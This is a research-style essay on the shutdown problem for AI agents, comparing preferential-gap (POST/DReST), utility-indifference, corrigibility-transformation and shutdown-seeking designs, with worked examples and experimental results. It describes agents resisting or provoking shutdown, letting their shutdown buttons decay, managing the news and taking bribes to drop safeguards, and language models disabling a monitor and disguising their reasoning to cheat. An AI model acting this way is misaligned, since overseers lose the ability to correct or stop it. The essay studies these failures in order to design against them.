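Suppose that X has a higher total than Y but does worse at some length. Take a lottery X′ that is slightly worse than X but still has a higher total than Y. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to X′. Then move utility in small steps from lengths where X′ is better than Y to lengths where it is worse. The agent is indifferent to each step, because of the common unit and a version of the condition that moving probability between things of equal standing changes nothing. The steps eventually produce a lottery that is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Y. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

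For the fact-finding case, with a fact counting equally in short and long lives, the totals are:

| Action | Facts if the life is short | Facts if it is long | Neutrality+ total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Prevent | 40 | 140 | 180 | 130 |
| Cause | 40 | 140 | 180 | 50 |

The margin in favor of Leave is 20 however much the agent has to lose. If 10,000 facts were still to come instead of 100, a plain maximizer would give up nearly 4,000 facts to prevent a press. But the neutral agent would compare 10,100 with 10,080 and still choose Leave.

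In the earlier choice, the plan that finds 1 fact immediately has a total of 2, and the plan that finds 3 later has a total of 3. So the agent invests, and its patience does not lead it to resist shutdown. It behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, but it doesn't need that false belief and can know exactly how to jam the button.

A drawback of fixed weights is that they don't change with new information. An agent with equal weights still picks the plan that yields its facts later, even if the operators announce that they will almost certainly shut it down after the next step. With a 0.99 chance of shutdown, that plan yields 0.03 facts on average, while the other yields 1.

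### When an action rules out a length

Neutrality and Neutrality+ both require same-length lotteries. Suppose Prevent reduced the chance of a press to zero instead of 0.1. Then only the long life would be possible under Prevent, while both lengths would be possible under Leave. These are part-shared lotteries, and a POST-agent has no preference between them. On the behavioral definition, it would therefore sometimes choose Prevent, even if that meant 40 fewer facts, because improving or worsening either lottery would not create a preference.

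We can't restore the result by adding up the remaining lengths. The sums are 140 for Prevent and 200 for Leave, but this compares one term with two, and nothing in the derivation supports that comparison.

Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces such a choice. It would face one only if it gave some length a probability of exactly zero after one of its actions. If it updates on evidence in the standard way, it could then never raise that probability, whatever it observed, and it would accept a bet against that length on any terms. No sensible agent would be that certain, because its operators might find another way to switch it off.

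This seems right for ideal reasoners, but it makes the design's safety depend on the difference between a tiny probability and zero. In theory, the agent reliably leaves the button alone when the probability is one in a billion but chooses at random when it is zero. A trained network has no explicit list of probabilities to check, and it might treat a sufficiently unlikely event as impossible. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

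### Where a neutral agent would still interfere

The argument so far shows that a neutral agent won't give up anything to interfere, so it doesn't cover interference that requires no sacrifice. If Prevent and Cause also yielded 50 facts now, all three actions would total 200, and the agent would pick among them at random. Interference also requires no sacrifice in the First Theorem's setting. Thornley replies that resistance nearly always takes some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. People can also increase what the agent must give up to resist. A weak and inconsistent aversion to resisting shutdown would be useless as the only safeguard, but it is enough to break a tie.

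A second exception arises when the agent learns something from surviving. Suppose an agent that fought off a press would see its success as a sign of its own power, and so would expect 125 further facts instead of 100. Prevent then totals 40 + 165 = 205, which is more than 200. Thornley has three replies. First, surviving after leaving the button alone is also good news, because it suggests that people are content to let the agent work. Second, surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so an agent that wanted such evidence would make feeble attempts, which would mostly fail. Third, the effect shrinks as the agent learns how powerful it is.

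The exception that worries me most, if a report may be allowed a worry, is what Soares and colleagues called managing the news.

An agent manages the news when it arranges in advance to resist shutdown if it hears good news, or to seek shutdown if it hears bad news. Suppose the fact-finding agent has 50 facts and is about to open an archive, which has an even chance of being empty or holding 100 more facts. If the archive is empty, the agent runs to the end and finds nothing more. If it is full, the chance of a press is 0.8. The average long life then contains 66.7 facts and the short life contains 50, so doing nothing totals 116.7. The agent can instead use up 10 facts to set up a helper program that lowers the chance of a press to 0.2 if the archive is full. A larger share of its long lives then include the full archive, so the average long life contains 84.4 facts. The short life contains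 40, and the total is 124.4. A neutral agent therefore sets up the helper, although it refuses to give up the same number of facts in the original case.

Thornley accepts that Neutrality+ has this flaw but argues that it will rarely matter. The agent has to bind itself in advance, because once it has seen the archive it no longer has any reason to resist. Binding itself takes resources, and the agent won't do it if it takes too many. The agent will also use whichever method takes the fewest resources, even a conspicuous one, since it has no preference against being caught and shut down early. The point about conspicuousness is good and follows from the formula. The point about resources is weaker for software agents, which can often schedule a program to run later using very few.

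### Training with a penalty for repetition

To train a POST-agent, developers have to get it to choose at random between lengths and to do as well as it can within each. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, test a reward function designed for this, which they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays through the same small environment many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing lives of the same length. In run number *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

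λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in this one, and *k* is the number of lengths available. If the agent had divided its runs equally, each length would have come up (*i* − 1)/*k* times by now, so the exponent measures how far the agent has overused this one. *m* is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* means that a long run with many coins earns no more than a short run with few, provided the agent collects everything it can in each.

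With two runs, two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the maximum earns 1 on the first run. On the second, it earns about 0.949 if it repeats the first run's length and 1.054 if it switches. Over both runs, an agent that always picks the same length earns 1.949, while one that tosses a fair coin each time earns 2.001 on average. But an agent that remembered its first choice could earn 2.054 by switching.

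The agent must not remember the earlier lengths or have any way to tell the runs apart, because its best policy would then be a fixed rotation, which involves no random choice. When it can't rotate, its best policy is to choose the length by flipping a fair coin. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, every policy that maximizes expected DReST reward is maximally useful and maximally neutral.

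Usefulness is the fraction of coins the agent is expected to collect, out of those available in a life of the length it chose. The neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, the score ranges from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an agent that picks each half the time. An agent that picks one of them about 79 percent of the time scores 0.75. The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't show whether training will find them.

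### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues first tried DReST on very simple agents in gridworlds, which are small boards where the agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, and stepping on a certain square adds four more. The board has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. An ideal agent collects the 2 in short runs and the 3 in long ones, and steps on the delay square half the time. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward to become good at collecting coins.

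Training rewards the agent for delaying its shutdown half the time because an agent that never did so would prefer shorter lives, and might later give something up to hasten its own shutdown. The researchers expect the agent to stop choosing at random once the lengths of its possible lives become uncertain, because the argument for Neutrality then applies.

Each of those agents trained in a single gridworld, so the results don't show whether the behavior carries over to new ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They designed boards of up to five squares by five and split the designs into training and test sets before adding rotated and reflected copies, so no agent trained on a variant of a test board. This gave 976 boards for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. They trained the agents with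 PPO and A2C, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, for 100 million steps each.

On the test boards, DReST agents scored higher on usefulness than agents trained with the ordinary reward, by 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random also keeps an agent from overfitting to its training boards. The April version of the paper reports DReST scores of 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality with PPO, and 0.75 and 0.77 with A2C. These are well below the maximum, which an optimal policy would reach according to the theorem.

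The language models did better. Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two fairly small open models, on written descriptions of such boards with five possible courses of action. In one example, the model can take a coin worth 2 that is already within reach, or press a button for more time and reach a coin worth 4. A useful and neutral model splits its answers evenly between these two options. On held-out prompts, both models scored close to the maximum for usefulness and neutrality.

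The most informative test put the models in a situation unlike their training, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred. This is the choice that Neutrality is about, and the theory predicts that a neutral agent never pays. The July version of the paper reports:

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest option, before and after |
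|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.59, 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The change is in the right direction, and encouragingly, it appeared without training on this kind of choice. But 0.30 is still high. A model that interfered with probability 0.30 at each of five separate opportunities would interfere at least once with probability about 0.83. Judging by the right-hand column, a partial remedy is to have the model always take its most likely option, which would nearly eliminate the interference in this test. This would also remove the randomness that counts as a lack of preference under the behavioral definition, so it would be strange to rely on it when training for POST.

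The remaining interference may have arisen because the models learned to choose at random whenever shutdown comes up, and sometimes did so even when they should have refused to pay. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened.

### Recklessness and lost performance

A neutral agent won't avoid an action just because it makes its operators more likely to shut it down. Suppose the fact-finding agent could break into a private database, which would let it find 52 facts now instead of 50 but raise the chance of the shutdown button being pressed to 0.99. It would find 52 facts in total if the button is pressed and 152 if it isn't. The sum under Neutrality+ is 204, which is higher than without the break-in, so the agent breaks in. On average it then finds 53 facts, compared with 100 if it had left the database alone.

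Thornley gives a similar example about stealing money and makes two main points in reply. First, the agent lets us shut it down after doing something we dislike, which is much better than resisting. Second, we can then retrain it to care about not stealing. Developers would have to get POST right the first time, but could correct everything else by trial and error. This is a considerable advantage if the harm is small enough to recover from, but no help if the reckless act is itself the catastrophe.

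The recklessness is limited to some kinds of danger. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car has not shut down. The robot's life can be the same length with or without the accident, so it can prefer to wait for a gap in the traffic.

Thorstad objects more generally that neutrality hurts performance. In a gridworld where a run lasts two steps and pressing a button adds three more, an agent with an ordinary reward learns to press the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent randomizes between two-step and five-step runs. If it can reach one coin in the two-step run, it averages one and a half coins, yet both agents get the maximum score for usefulness. The loss grows without limit as more coins are placed within reach of the five-step run.

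Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he'll be better off with the money, so he shouldn't pay his taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and has a good answer to the objection. The tax evader goes wrong because he prefers paying and staying free to keeping his money and going to jail. The POST-agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths, so it makes no mistake when judged by its own preferences.

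But its users may have that preference, and Thorstad's complaint is on their behalf. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. How much is lost depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If the operators do, they can keep a productive agent running by not pressing the button, so it matters little that the agent doesn't care. The loss is greater when the agent's own conduct determines how long it runs, as in the database case. Users would then want the agent to take care not to give people reasons to shut it down, but it is hard to train an agent to do that without also giving it a reason to stop people from shutting it down.

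### Money pumps and the completion of preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences can make trades that leave it worse off. Suppose it has a long life with 100 facts. It has no preference between that and a short life with 50 facts, so it may swap one for the other. It also has no preference between the short life and a long life with 90 facts, so it may swap again. It then has a long life with 10 fewer facts than it started with, even though it could have refused either swap.

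The agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Before the first swap, it resolves never to end up with the 90 facts if it could have kept the 100. Some philosophers object that this is irrational, because the agent's choice at the second swap then depends on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that developers only need to know whether an agent can choose this way, and evidently it can. Developers would still have to train the agent to be resolute.

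Thornley takes a second kind of money pump more seriously. Neutral agents violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, since mixing two lotteries with a third can reverse the agent's preference between them. The same feature leads them to manage the news. To protect itself, an agent might change its preferences, and the new ones might give it a reason to resist shutdown. Here too, Thornley relies on such changes being costly and, for a neutral agent, easy to notice.

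In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences tend to end up acting as if their preferences were complete. They picture such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. The members turn down many trades that would help one of them a lot and hurt another a little. If they expect a series of such trades, some favoring one member and some another, they can all do better by agreeing in advance to accept them. Enough such agreements set a fixed exchange rate between the members' interests, and the committee then behaves like a single agent with complete preferences.

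By contrast, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a rule that avoids plans worse than others it could have chosen, without coming to act as if its preferences were complete. Such an agent's preferences might still become complete, but avoiding losses doesn't by itself require it. Wentworth and Lorell also model a preferential gap differently from Thornley. Their committee keeps what it has when its members disagree, whereas Thornley's agent chooses at random.

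The disagreement matters less than it seems to for POST-agents, because Neutrality+ already contains a fixed exchange rate. Thornley points out that his agents have complete preferences over same-length lotteries, and he expects those to be the only choices they face in deployment. The important question is whether the completed preferences take account of the chance of each length. If a committee had one member who cared about facts in short lives and another who cared about facts in long ones, they might well agree to trade a few facts in short lives for many in long ones. But neither would agree to Prevent in the fact-finding case, because the first would lose 10 facts if the life is short and the second would lose 10 if it is long. Bargaining between the rankings therefore doesn't lead to ordinary interference, though the second member would welcome the helper program that manages the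 news.

### Would training for capability complete the preferences?

Pressure from training is a greater danger than the agent's own reflection. Thornley argues that ordinary training will teach agents not to spend resources to shift between things they have no preference between. For example, if an agent is fetching coffee and two cups are identical, its user doesn't care which one it brings. Bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup would waste the user's money, so training corrects it. In general, Thornley says, when a trained agent chooses at random, the user probably doesn't mind which option it picks.

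This holds for coffee cups but often fails for lengths of life. A DReST agent chooses at random between lengths because training rewarded it for doing so, and its users may care a great deal how long it runs. Suppose developers later train the fact-finding agent on the total number of facts it finds, in an environment where it can influence when a run ends. Prevent earns 30 more facts on average than Leave, so this training would consistently favor Prevent. With enough of it, the agent would come to weigh each length by its probability, which Neutrality+ rules out. This could happen without the agent noticing the change in its preferences or having any reason to make it.

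Developers could avoid this by using DReST throughout, or by making sure that agents can't affect the length of a run during other training. In a realistic task, nobody can calculate *m*, the most the agent could have achieved in a given time, but Cullen and colleagues note that a rough estimate is enough for the first option. With an estimate, the agent won't choose each length equally often, but its choice will still be random, which is enough for the argument for Neutrality. The second option is harder for agents that work on long tasks, because finishing early, running out of budget and annoying the user all affect how long a run lasts.

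Greater capability doesn't in itself require an agent to care about when it shuts down. But the usual training for capability may teach the agent to care if reward adds up over time and the agent can influence how long it runs. A direct test would be to take a model that has learned neutrality, train it further on long tasks with an ordinary reward, and then see whether it gives up some reward to influence its shutdown.

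## Making the agent indifferent to the button

The first proposal for stopping an agent from interfering with its button leaves the agent's preferences complete and tries to make it exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully knows, and a person in a room with a detonator, ready to set off explosives if the AI turns hostile. This adds little safety, because the AI only has to get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

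A fixed shutdown payoff can't keep an agent indifferent for long, because the agent's prospects change as it works. Soares and colleagues point out that an initially indifferent agent that wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid shutdown, and one whose prospects get worse has a reason to cause it. Armstrong's solution is a payoff that changes with the agent's prospects.

### The correcting term

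Soares and colleagues study a version of this idea in their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N, the programmers' working utility function. If somebody does, it is U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction that depends on the agent's first action *a*:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term removes the agent's reason to prevent a press by adding the utility it would have expected without one. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, which could otherwise give it a reason to cause a press. Whatever the agent does first, it then expects the same utility with a press as without. It still shuts down when told to, because the correction is fixed by then and its last choice can change only U_S.

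In the fact-finding case, let U_S count the facts found before the press, minus a large penalty for failing to shut down.

| Action | Facts if pressed | Correction | Credited total if pressed | Total if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Prevent | 40 | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Cause | 40 | 100 | 140 | 140 |

The chance of a press no longer matters, and the agent chooses Leave. With 10,000 facts still to come, it would compare 10,050 with 10,040 and still choose Leave. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent won't accept any loss in U_N just to change the probability of a press.

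As with a fixed payoff, the balance has to be nearly exact. If the correction were more than 25 facts too small, Prevent would beat Leave, and if it were more than 25 too large, Cause would beat Leave. A preferential gap is more robust because small errors don't remove it. An agent that computes the correction from the same forecasts it acts on is fairly safe from such errors, since a mistaken forecast affects both sides of the comparison and cancels. The risk is greater when the correction comes from a separate program or an older estimate.

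### Why the correction depends on the options

This correction violates Option Set Independence, as Thornley observes, because the agent's preference between the same two lives can depend on what would have happened without the press. For example, a short life might contain 50 facts and a long life 120. If the agent would have found 100 more facts without the press, it credits the short life with 150 and prefers it to the long one. If it would have found only 40 more, it credits the short life with 90 and prefers the long one.

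The corrected agent avoids the Second Theorem because its preferences change with its prospects. An agent with fixed, complete preferences can't be indifferent between a short life and each of two long lives of unequal value. The corrected agent is indifferent between the short life and whichever long life it would otherwise have had, and which long life that is can change.

We could formally restore Option Set Independence by describing each life more fully, so that "50 facts, with 100 missed" and "50 facts, with 40 missed" count as different lives. But Thornley's trajectories include only what happened. The agent would also still care about what it could have had, and developers would still have to train it to care about that.

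### A button that nobody maintains

Now suppose that maintaining the button takes effort that would otherwise yield one fact. An agent that maintains the button finds 149 facts if nobody presses it, and an agent that lets it decay finds 150. The correction makes the pressed case worth the same as the unpressed one, so the agent compares 149 with 150 and lets the button decay.

Raising the penalty for failing to shut down doesn't help. Suppose U_S subtracts a million when the agent fails to shut down. An agent with a broken button then expects about a million less from U_S after a press, but the correction subtracts that expectation, which adds the million back. Soares and colleagues state in their last theorem that the agent prefers the action that is better under U_N, no matter how slight the advantage or how badly the action scores under U_S.

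The agent also has no incentive to build shutdown behavior into its successors. Their example is an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it won't spend any time on this if the time has another use. It also won't make any effort to keep its own shutdown behavior when it rewrites its code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, includes in its goal that the agent should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. The correction doesn't achieve this, because it removes any incentive to keep the switch along with the incentives to press or block it.

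Soares and colleagues think this failure is hard to repair because it follows from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. They trace it to a conflict between two of their conditions, because an agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button can't also make sacrifices to keep the button working. They also say that Armstrong's version avoids this neglect of the button but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs.

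### Planning as if nobody will press

Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the corrected agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this effective disbelief and list it among the goals of such methods. It is useful because the agent's real beliefs can stay accurate, but it also makes the agent plan badly when a press is likely. If the agent can either record 40 facts now or start a project that will yield 41 later, it starts the project even when its operators have announced that they will shut it down before then. A neutral agent of Thornley's kind would record the 40 facts, because they count whether or not it is shut down.

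Effective disbelief also leads the agent to manage the news. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But if the agent first builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press too. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to provoking a press on tails.

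Neutral agents have a milder form of this flaw. In the earlier archive example, where the archive is either empty or full, the agent could set up a helper program to block the press if the archive turned out to be full. The helper raises the average long life by about 28 facts, before subtracting the facts used up in making it. A neutral agent would use up at most 14 facts to make the helper, since it loses them in the short life too. An indifferent agent would use up nearly 28, because it doesn't count the short life.

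### Imagining a press instead of conditioning on one

The coin example depends on treating "nobody pressed the button" as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might avoid this. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe one such method, causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent evaluates each action as if something outside the situation had set the instruction. Setting the button to "unpressed" in this way gives the agent no evidence about the coin, so the arm is useless to it.

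The agent can also imagine the button pressed, which gives it a reason to prepare. Suppose it gives pressed and unpressed a weight of one half each, and U_S subtracts 1,000 for failing to shut down. Maintaining the button is worth 149 if it is unpressed and 49 if it is pressed, an average of 99. Neglecting it is worth 150 and −950, an average of −400, so the agent now maintains the button. In the original case, Leave averages 100 and either interference averages 90, so the agent still leaves the button alone.

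The agent's incentives depend on where the imagined change happens. If the agent imagines someone pressing the physical button, a broken wire lowers its expected utility. If it imagines the shutdown signal arriving at its own processor, neither the wire nor anything else that comes before the signal affects the calculation. The people who decide whether to press the button come before the imagined change in both cases, so, as Carey and Everitt note, causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep them properly informed.

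They propose a stricter standard, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- **Obedience.** The agent and any subagents are certain to shut down when the human asks.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline.

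An agent that meets all three conditions provably does not harm its user on average. The last condition closes a loophole that indifference leaves open. An agent that has made a hospital depend on it may be indifferent to its button, but the staff can't press it without endangering patients. The drawback is that vigilance and caution both refer to what is good for the human, and part of the appeal of indifference was that developers could use it without first working that out.

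### Putting the reward function inside the world

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that the agent neglects its shutdown behavior partly because of how Soares and colleagues modeled it. They gave the agent a utility function that sits outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anything else could change it. The agent uses its present function to judge all futures, including those in which it has a different one.

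Holtman tests the design on a simulated car factory whose controller can foresee everything. A petrol car earns 2 before the public presses a button and −2 afterward, while an electric car always earns 1. In each step the controller can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for a later press whenever lobbying has any effect. Holtman first tries raising the reward for electric cars after the press to a fixed value. A reward of exactly 2 stops the lobbying, but at 1.5 the controller lobbies for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one. He then adds a correction that the controller computes at the moment of the press. With this correction, it never lobbies at any of the lobbying powers he compares, which differ by a factor of up to 25.

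The corrected agent also tends to protect its reward function. It declines to rewrite the function in a way that would make its successor build the wrong cars by present standards. However, a large enough offer can overcome this protection. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies for delay. In some runs with more lobbying power, it starts lobbying before it accepts, to leave its successor better placed. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses until the offer exceeds 5,000 cars. But a penalty that large might lead an agent in the real world to guard against giant meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

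An agent that protects its reward function may still disable its button. Holtman also gives the agent an action that disables the button and changes that step's production. The agent leaves the button alone if disabling it lowers production, is indifferent if production stays the same, and disables it if production rises. Letting the fact-finder's button decay is an example of the last case, because it raises the total from 149 to 150.

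Holtman proposes building the button so that disabling it always uses up something the agent needs, and he considers such a design fairly easy to build. Engineers could, for example, cut the agent's computing power whenever the button fails a self-test. That would work in the upkeep case if the agent lost more than one fact because of the cut. But the self-test protects only the parts that engineers thought to test, and it needs upkeep too.

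### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) reaches similar numbers indirectly. Its method covers any change to an agent's goal and treats shutdown as one such change. It first lets the agent refuse a press without any loss. An agent that can ignore a press has no reason to use up resources preventing one, so every motive for prevention now affects only the choice of whether to accept or refuse the press.

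The second step removes the motive to refuse. The training program predicts how much reward each action would eventually bring under the original goal if the agent refused all changes. It pays the agent that amount immediately, whether or not the agent refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts

Here *s* is the current situation and Q is the predicted long-run reward. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, but it can still plan ahead because the prediction covers the future.

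In the fact-finding case, an agent that ignored a press would find 150 facts after Leave and 140 after either kind of interference. With a bonus of 1, leaving the button and accepting a press scores 151, leaving it and refusing scores 150, and interfering scores at most 141. The method also removes the incentive to manage the news, because the arm that presses the button on tails does not help an agent that would ignore the press, and building it would waste effort.

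Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the original goal until someone first requests a change. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation, and that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. An agent with the new goal also has no reason to resist being interrupted partway through an action.

Upkeep remains a problem. An agent that imagines itself refusing every press gains nothing from a working button, so it again compares 149 for maintaining the button with 150 for neglecting it, and lets it decay. Hudson notes in passing that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing changes when doing so leaves it no worse off, and recommends, as Holtman does, making the agent at least slightly worse off if it disrupts the channel. For successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any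 agent that would resist correction. This requires a list of the actions that create such agents, but Hudson elsewhere objects to listing forbidden actions because the agent may find some that nobody thought of.

The free refusal is itself a hazard. If training fails and the agent keeps its original goal, the developers have given it an easy way to ignore them. But taking the refusal away isn't safe either, as Hudson's first experiment illustrates. An agent crosses a small board to reach a target, and on the way passes a tile that requests shutdown nine times in ten. It can also make a detour to a button that disables the tile. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. These are the results with only that tile active:

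| Training | Accepted shutdown | Pushed the disabling button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 8% | 0% |
| Large extra reward for accepting shutdown | 9% | 0% |
| Ordinary reward, no way to refuse | 2% | 80% |
| Hudson's transformation | 92% | 0% |

The ordinary agents mostly walked across the tile and refused to shut down. Those that couldn't refuse mostly disabled the tile. The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as the tile triggered a shutdown request.

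In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised fruit triggered a change of goal. Ordinary agents rejected the change about 95 percent of the time, while transformed agents accepted it 95 to 98 percent of the time. Agents without the option to refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit, and collected less of the other fruit too. These are good results for small networks, and they match the theory's predictions. But Hudson tested the agents in the first experiment on the same four boards they had trained on, so that experiment can't show whether the behavior carries over to new situations.

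The third experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Hudson gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would block their code if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When their goal was to pass without getting caught and they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. Under a prompt describing the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to almost none. But this prompt told the models to "act as though you will disable the monitor", without disabling it. The result therefore shows mainly that the models followed an instruction, and leaves open whether training could give a model the same goal.

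### Safely interruptible learning

Some learning methods produce a kind of indifference without changing the reward. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studies agents whose operators sometimes override their actions during training. Such an agent may learn to avoid being overridden. Cullen and colleagues name Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA as methods that prevent this.

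The difference lies in how an algorithm values the next step. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After an action, it moves the estimate toward

reward + γ × (the highest estimate among the actions available next)

where γ discounts later rewards. SARSA uses the estimate for the action that actually comes next. Suppose the fact-finder chooses Leave, and half the time its operators override its next action and make it stop. SARSA averages over what happened and values Leave at 100 facts and Prevent at 130, so it learns to prevent interruptions. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow, even when the operators have just forced a different one. It values Leave at 150 and Prevent at 140, just as Armstrong's correction does.

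Q-learning has this property because it is off-policy: it can learn about one way of behaving while the agent behaves in another. It can therefore learn from an interruption as it would from any other unusual action. The modified SARSA gets the same effect by using the action the agent would have taken without the interruption. Both methods require that the agent sometimes continue uninterrupted, because if operators stopped it every time, it would never learn that there were 100 more facts to find.

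This works only if the algorithm treats an interruption as a choice of action. If the press instead puts the agent into an "off" state from which it can find no more facts, Q-learning assigns that state a value of zero. It then values Leave at 100 and Prevent at 130, like any other maximizer. Hudson therefore describes the method as restricted to settings where the agent's picture of the world includes neither itself nor the shutdown signal. That excludes a capable agent that reads about its own off-switch. Also, developers usually train language-model agents with on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn from the rewards the agent actually receives, so the rewards it loses when someone stops it affect what it learns.

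### Would training produce a fixed utility function instead?

None of these experiments tests whether a trained agent keeps a utility function that changes with its options. There is a simple way for training to go wrong. Suppose developers train the fact-finder with Armstrong's correction, in situations where about 100 facts are always still to come. The correction is then always about 100. An agent that learned the intended rule would do well in training, but so would one that had learned that a press is worth 100 facts. The second agent has a fixed utility function, and its behavior changes when the stakes do:

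| Facts still to come | Leave | Prevent | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 59 | 131 | Cause |
| 100 | 150 | 140 | 140 | Leave |
| 1,000 | 600 | 950 | 230 | Prevent |

The agent leaves the button alone only while it has between 75 and 125 facts left to find. Developers who tested it inside that range would think they had made it indifferent to the button.

Varying the stakes in training would make the fixed rule fit badly. The intended rule is also not very hard for a capable agent to learn, since it requires only an estimate of its own prospects, which it needs for planning anyway. So training could probably produce indifference across the range of stakes it covers. But far beyond that range, any small error in how the agent scales the correction would grow with the stakes, while interfering with the button might take no more resources than before.

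Keeping the rule is harder than learning it. Soares and colleagues' agent would drop the correction if doing so freed enough computing power to find one more fact, for the same reason that it neglects the button. Holtman's agent would also drop it, but only for a larger gain. Ordinary training on the total number of facts could also remove the rule without any decision by the agent, just as it could remove a neutral agent's neutrality.

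Hudson is more optimistic about the transformed goal, and suggests that a network may care only about the immediate reward by default, developing long-term goals only if something in training requires them. This is plausible for a network trained from scratch on the transformed reward, as in the board experiments, but less so for a model that developers have already trained on long tasks, where it earned reward by caring about outcomes many steps later.

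## Agents that want to be shut down

Preferential gaps and indifference both remove an agent's preference about its button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose giving it a strong preference instead. Their agent's only final goal is to shut down. It can satisfy every condition of the shutdown theorems. In the Second Theorem's example, it prefers the short life in all 36 pairs. The First Theorem then implies that it will reliably choose Cause, which Goldstein and Robinson accept.

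The proposal gives up the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad also drops the ban, and doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. That is reasonable in that case, but a shutdown-seeking agent also wants to stop when it is halfway through harmless and useful work, so it matters a great deal what it would do to get shut down.

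In return, the designers no longer need the exact balance that indifference requires. If the agent values a press of the shutdown button far above anything else, the design can tolerate large errors in the size of that gap.

### Work as the price of shutdown

The agent is useful only if something prevents it from simply shutting itself down. Goldstein and Robinson call this an unfriendly environment. If developers worry that an agent will learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in exchange for finished tasks. An agent that can't crack the code has to do the tasks. If it learns to crack codes, it opens the safe and switches itself off, and has no reason to use its new skill on anyone. Developers could put the shutdown procedure on a website if the agent should stay off the internet. They could also order an agent not to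 shut down, so that it can shut down early only by learning to disobey.

The goal therefore works as a tripwire. An agent that escapes control shuts itself down, which alerts the developers that their control has failed. The online essay *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, named after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist, describes the same idea but acknowledges that we might not know how to program such a goal in a stable form.

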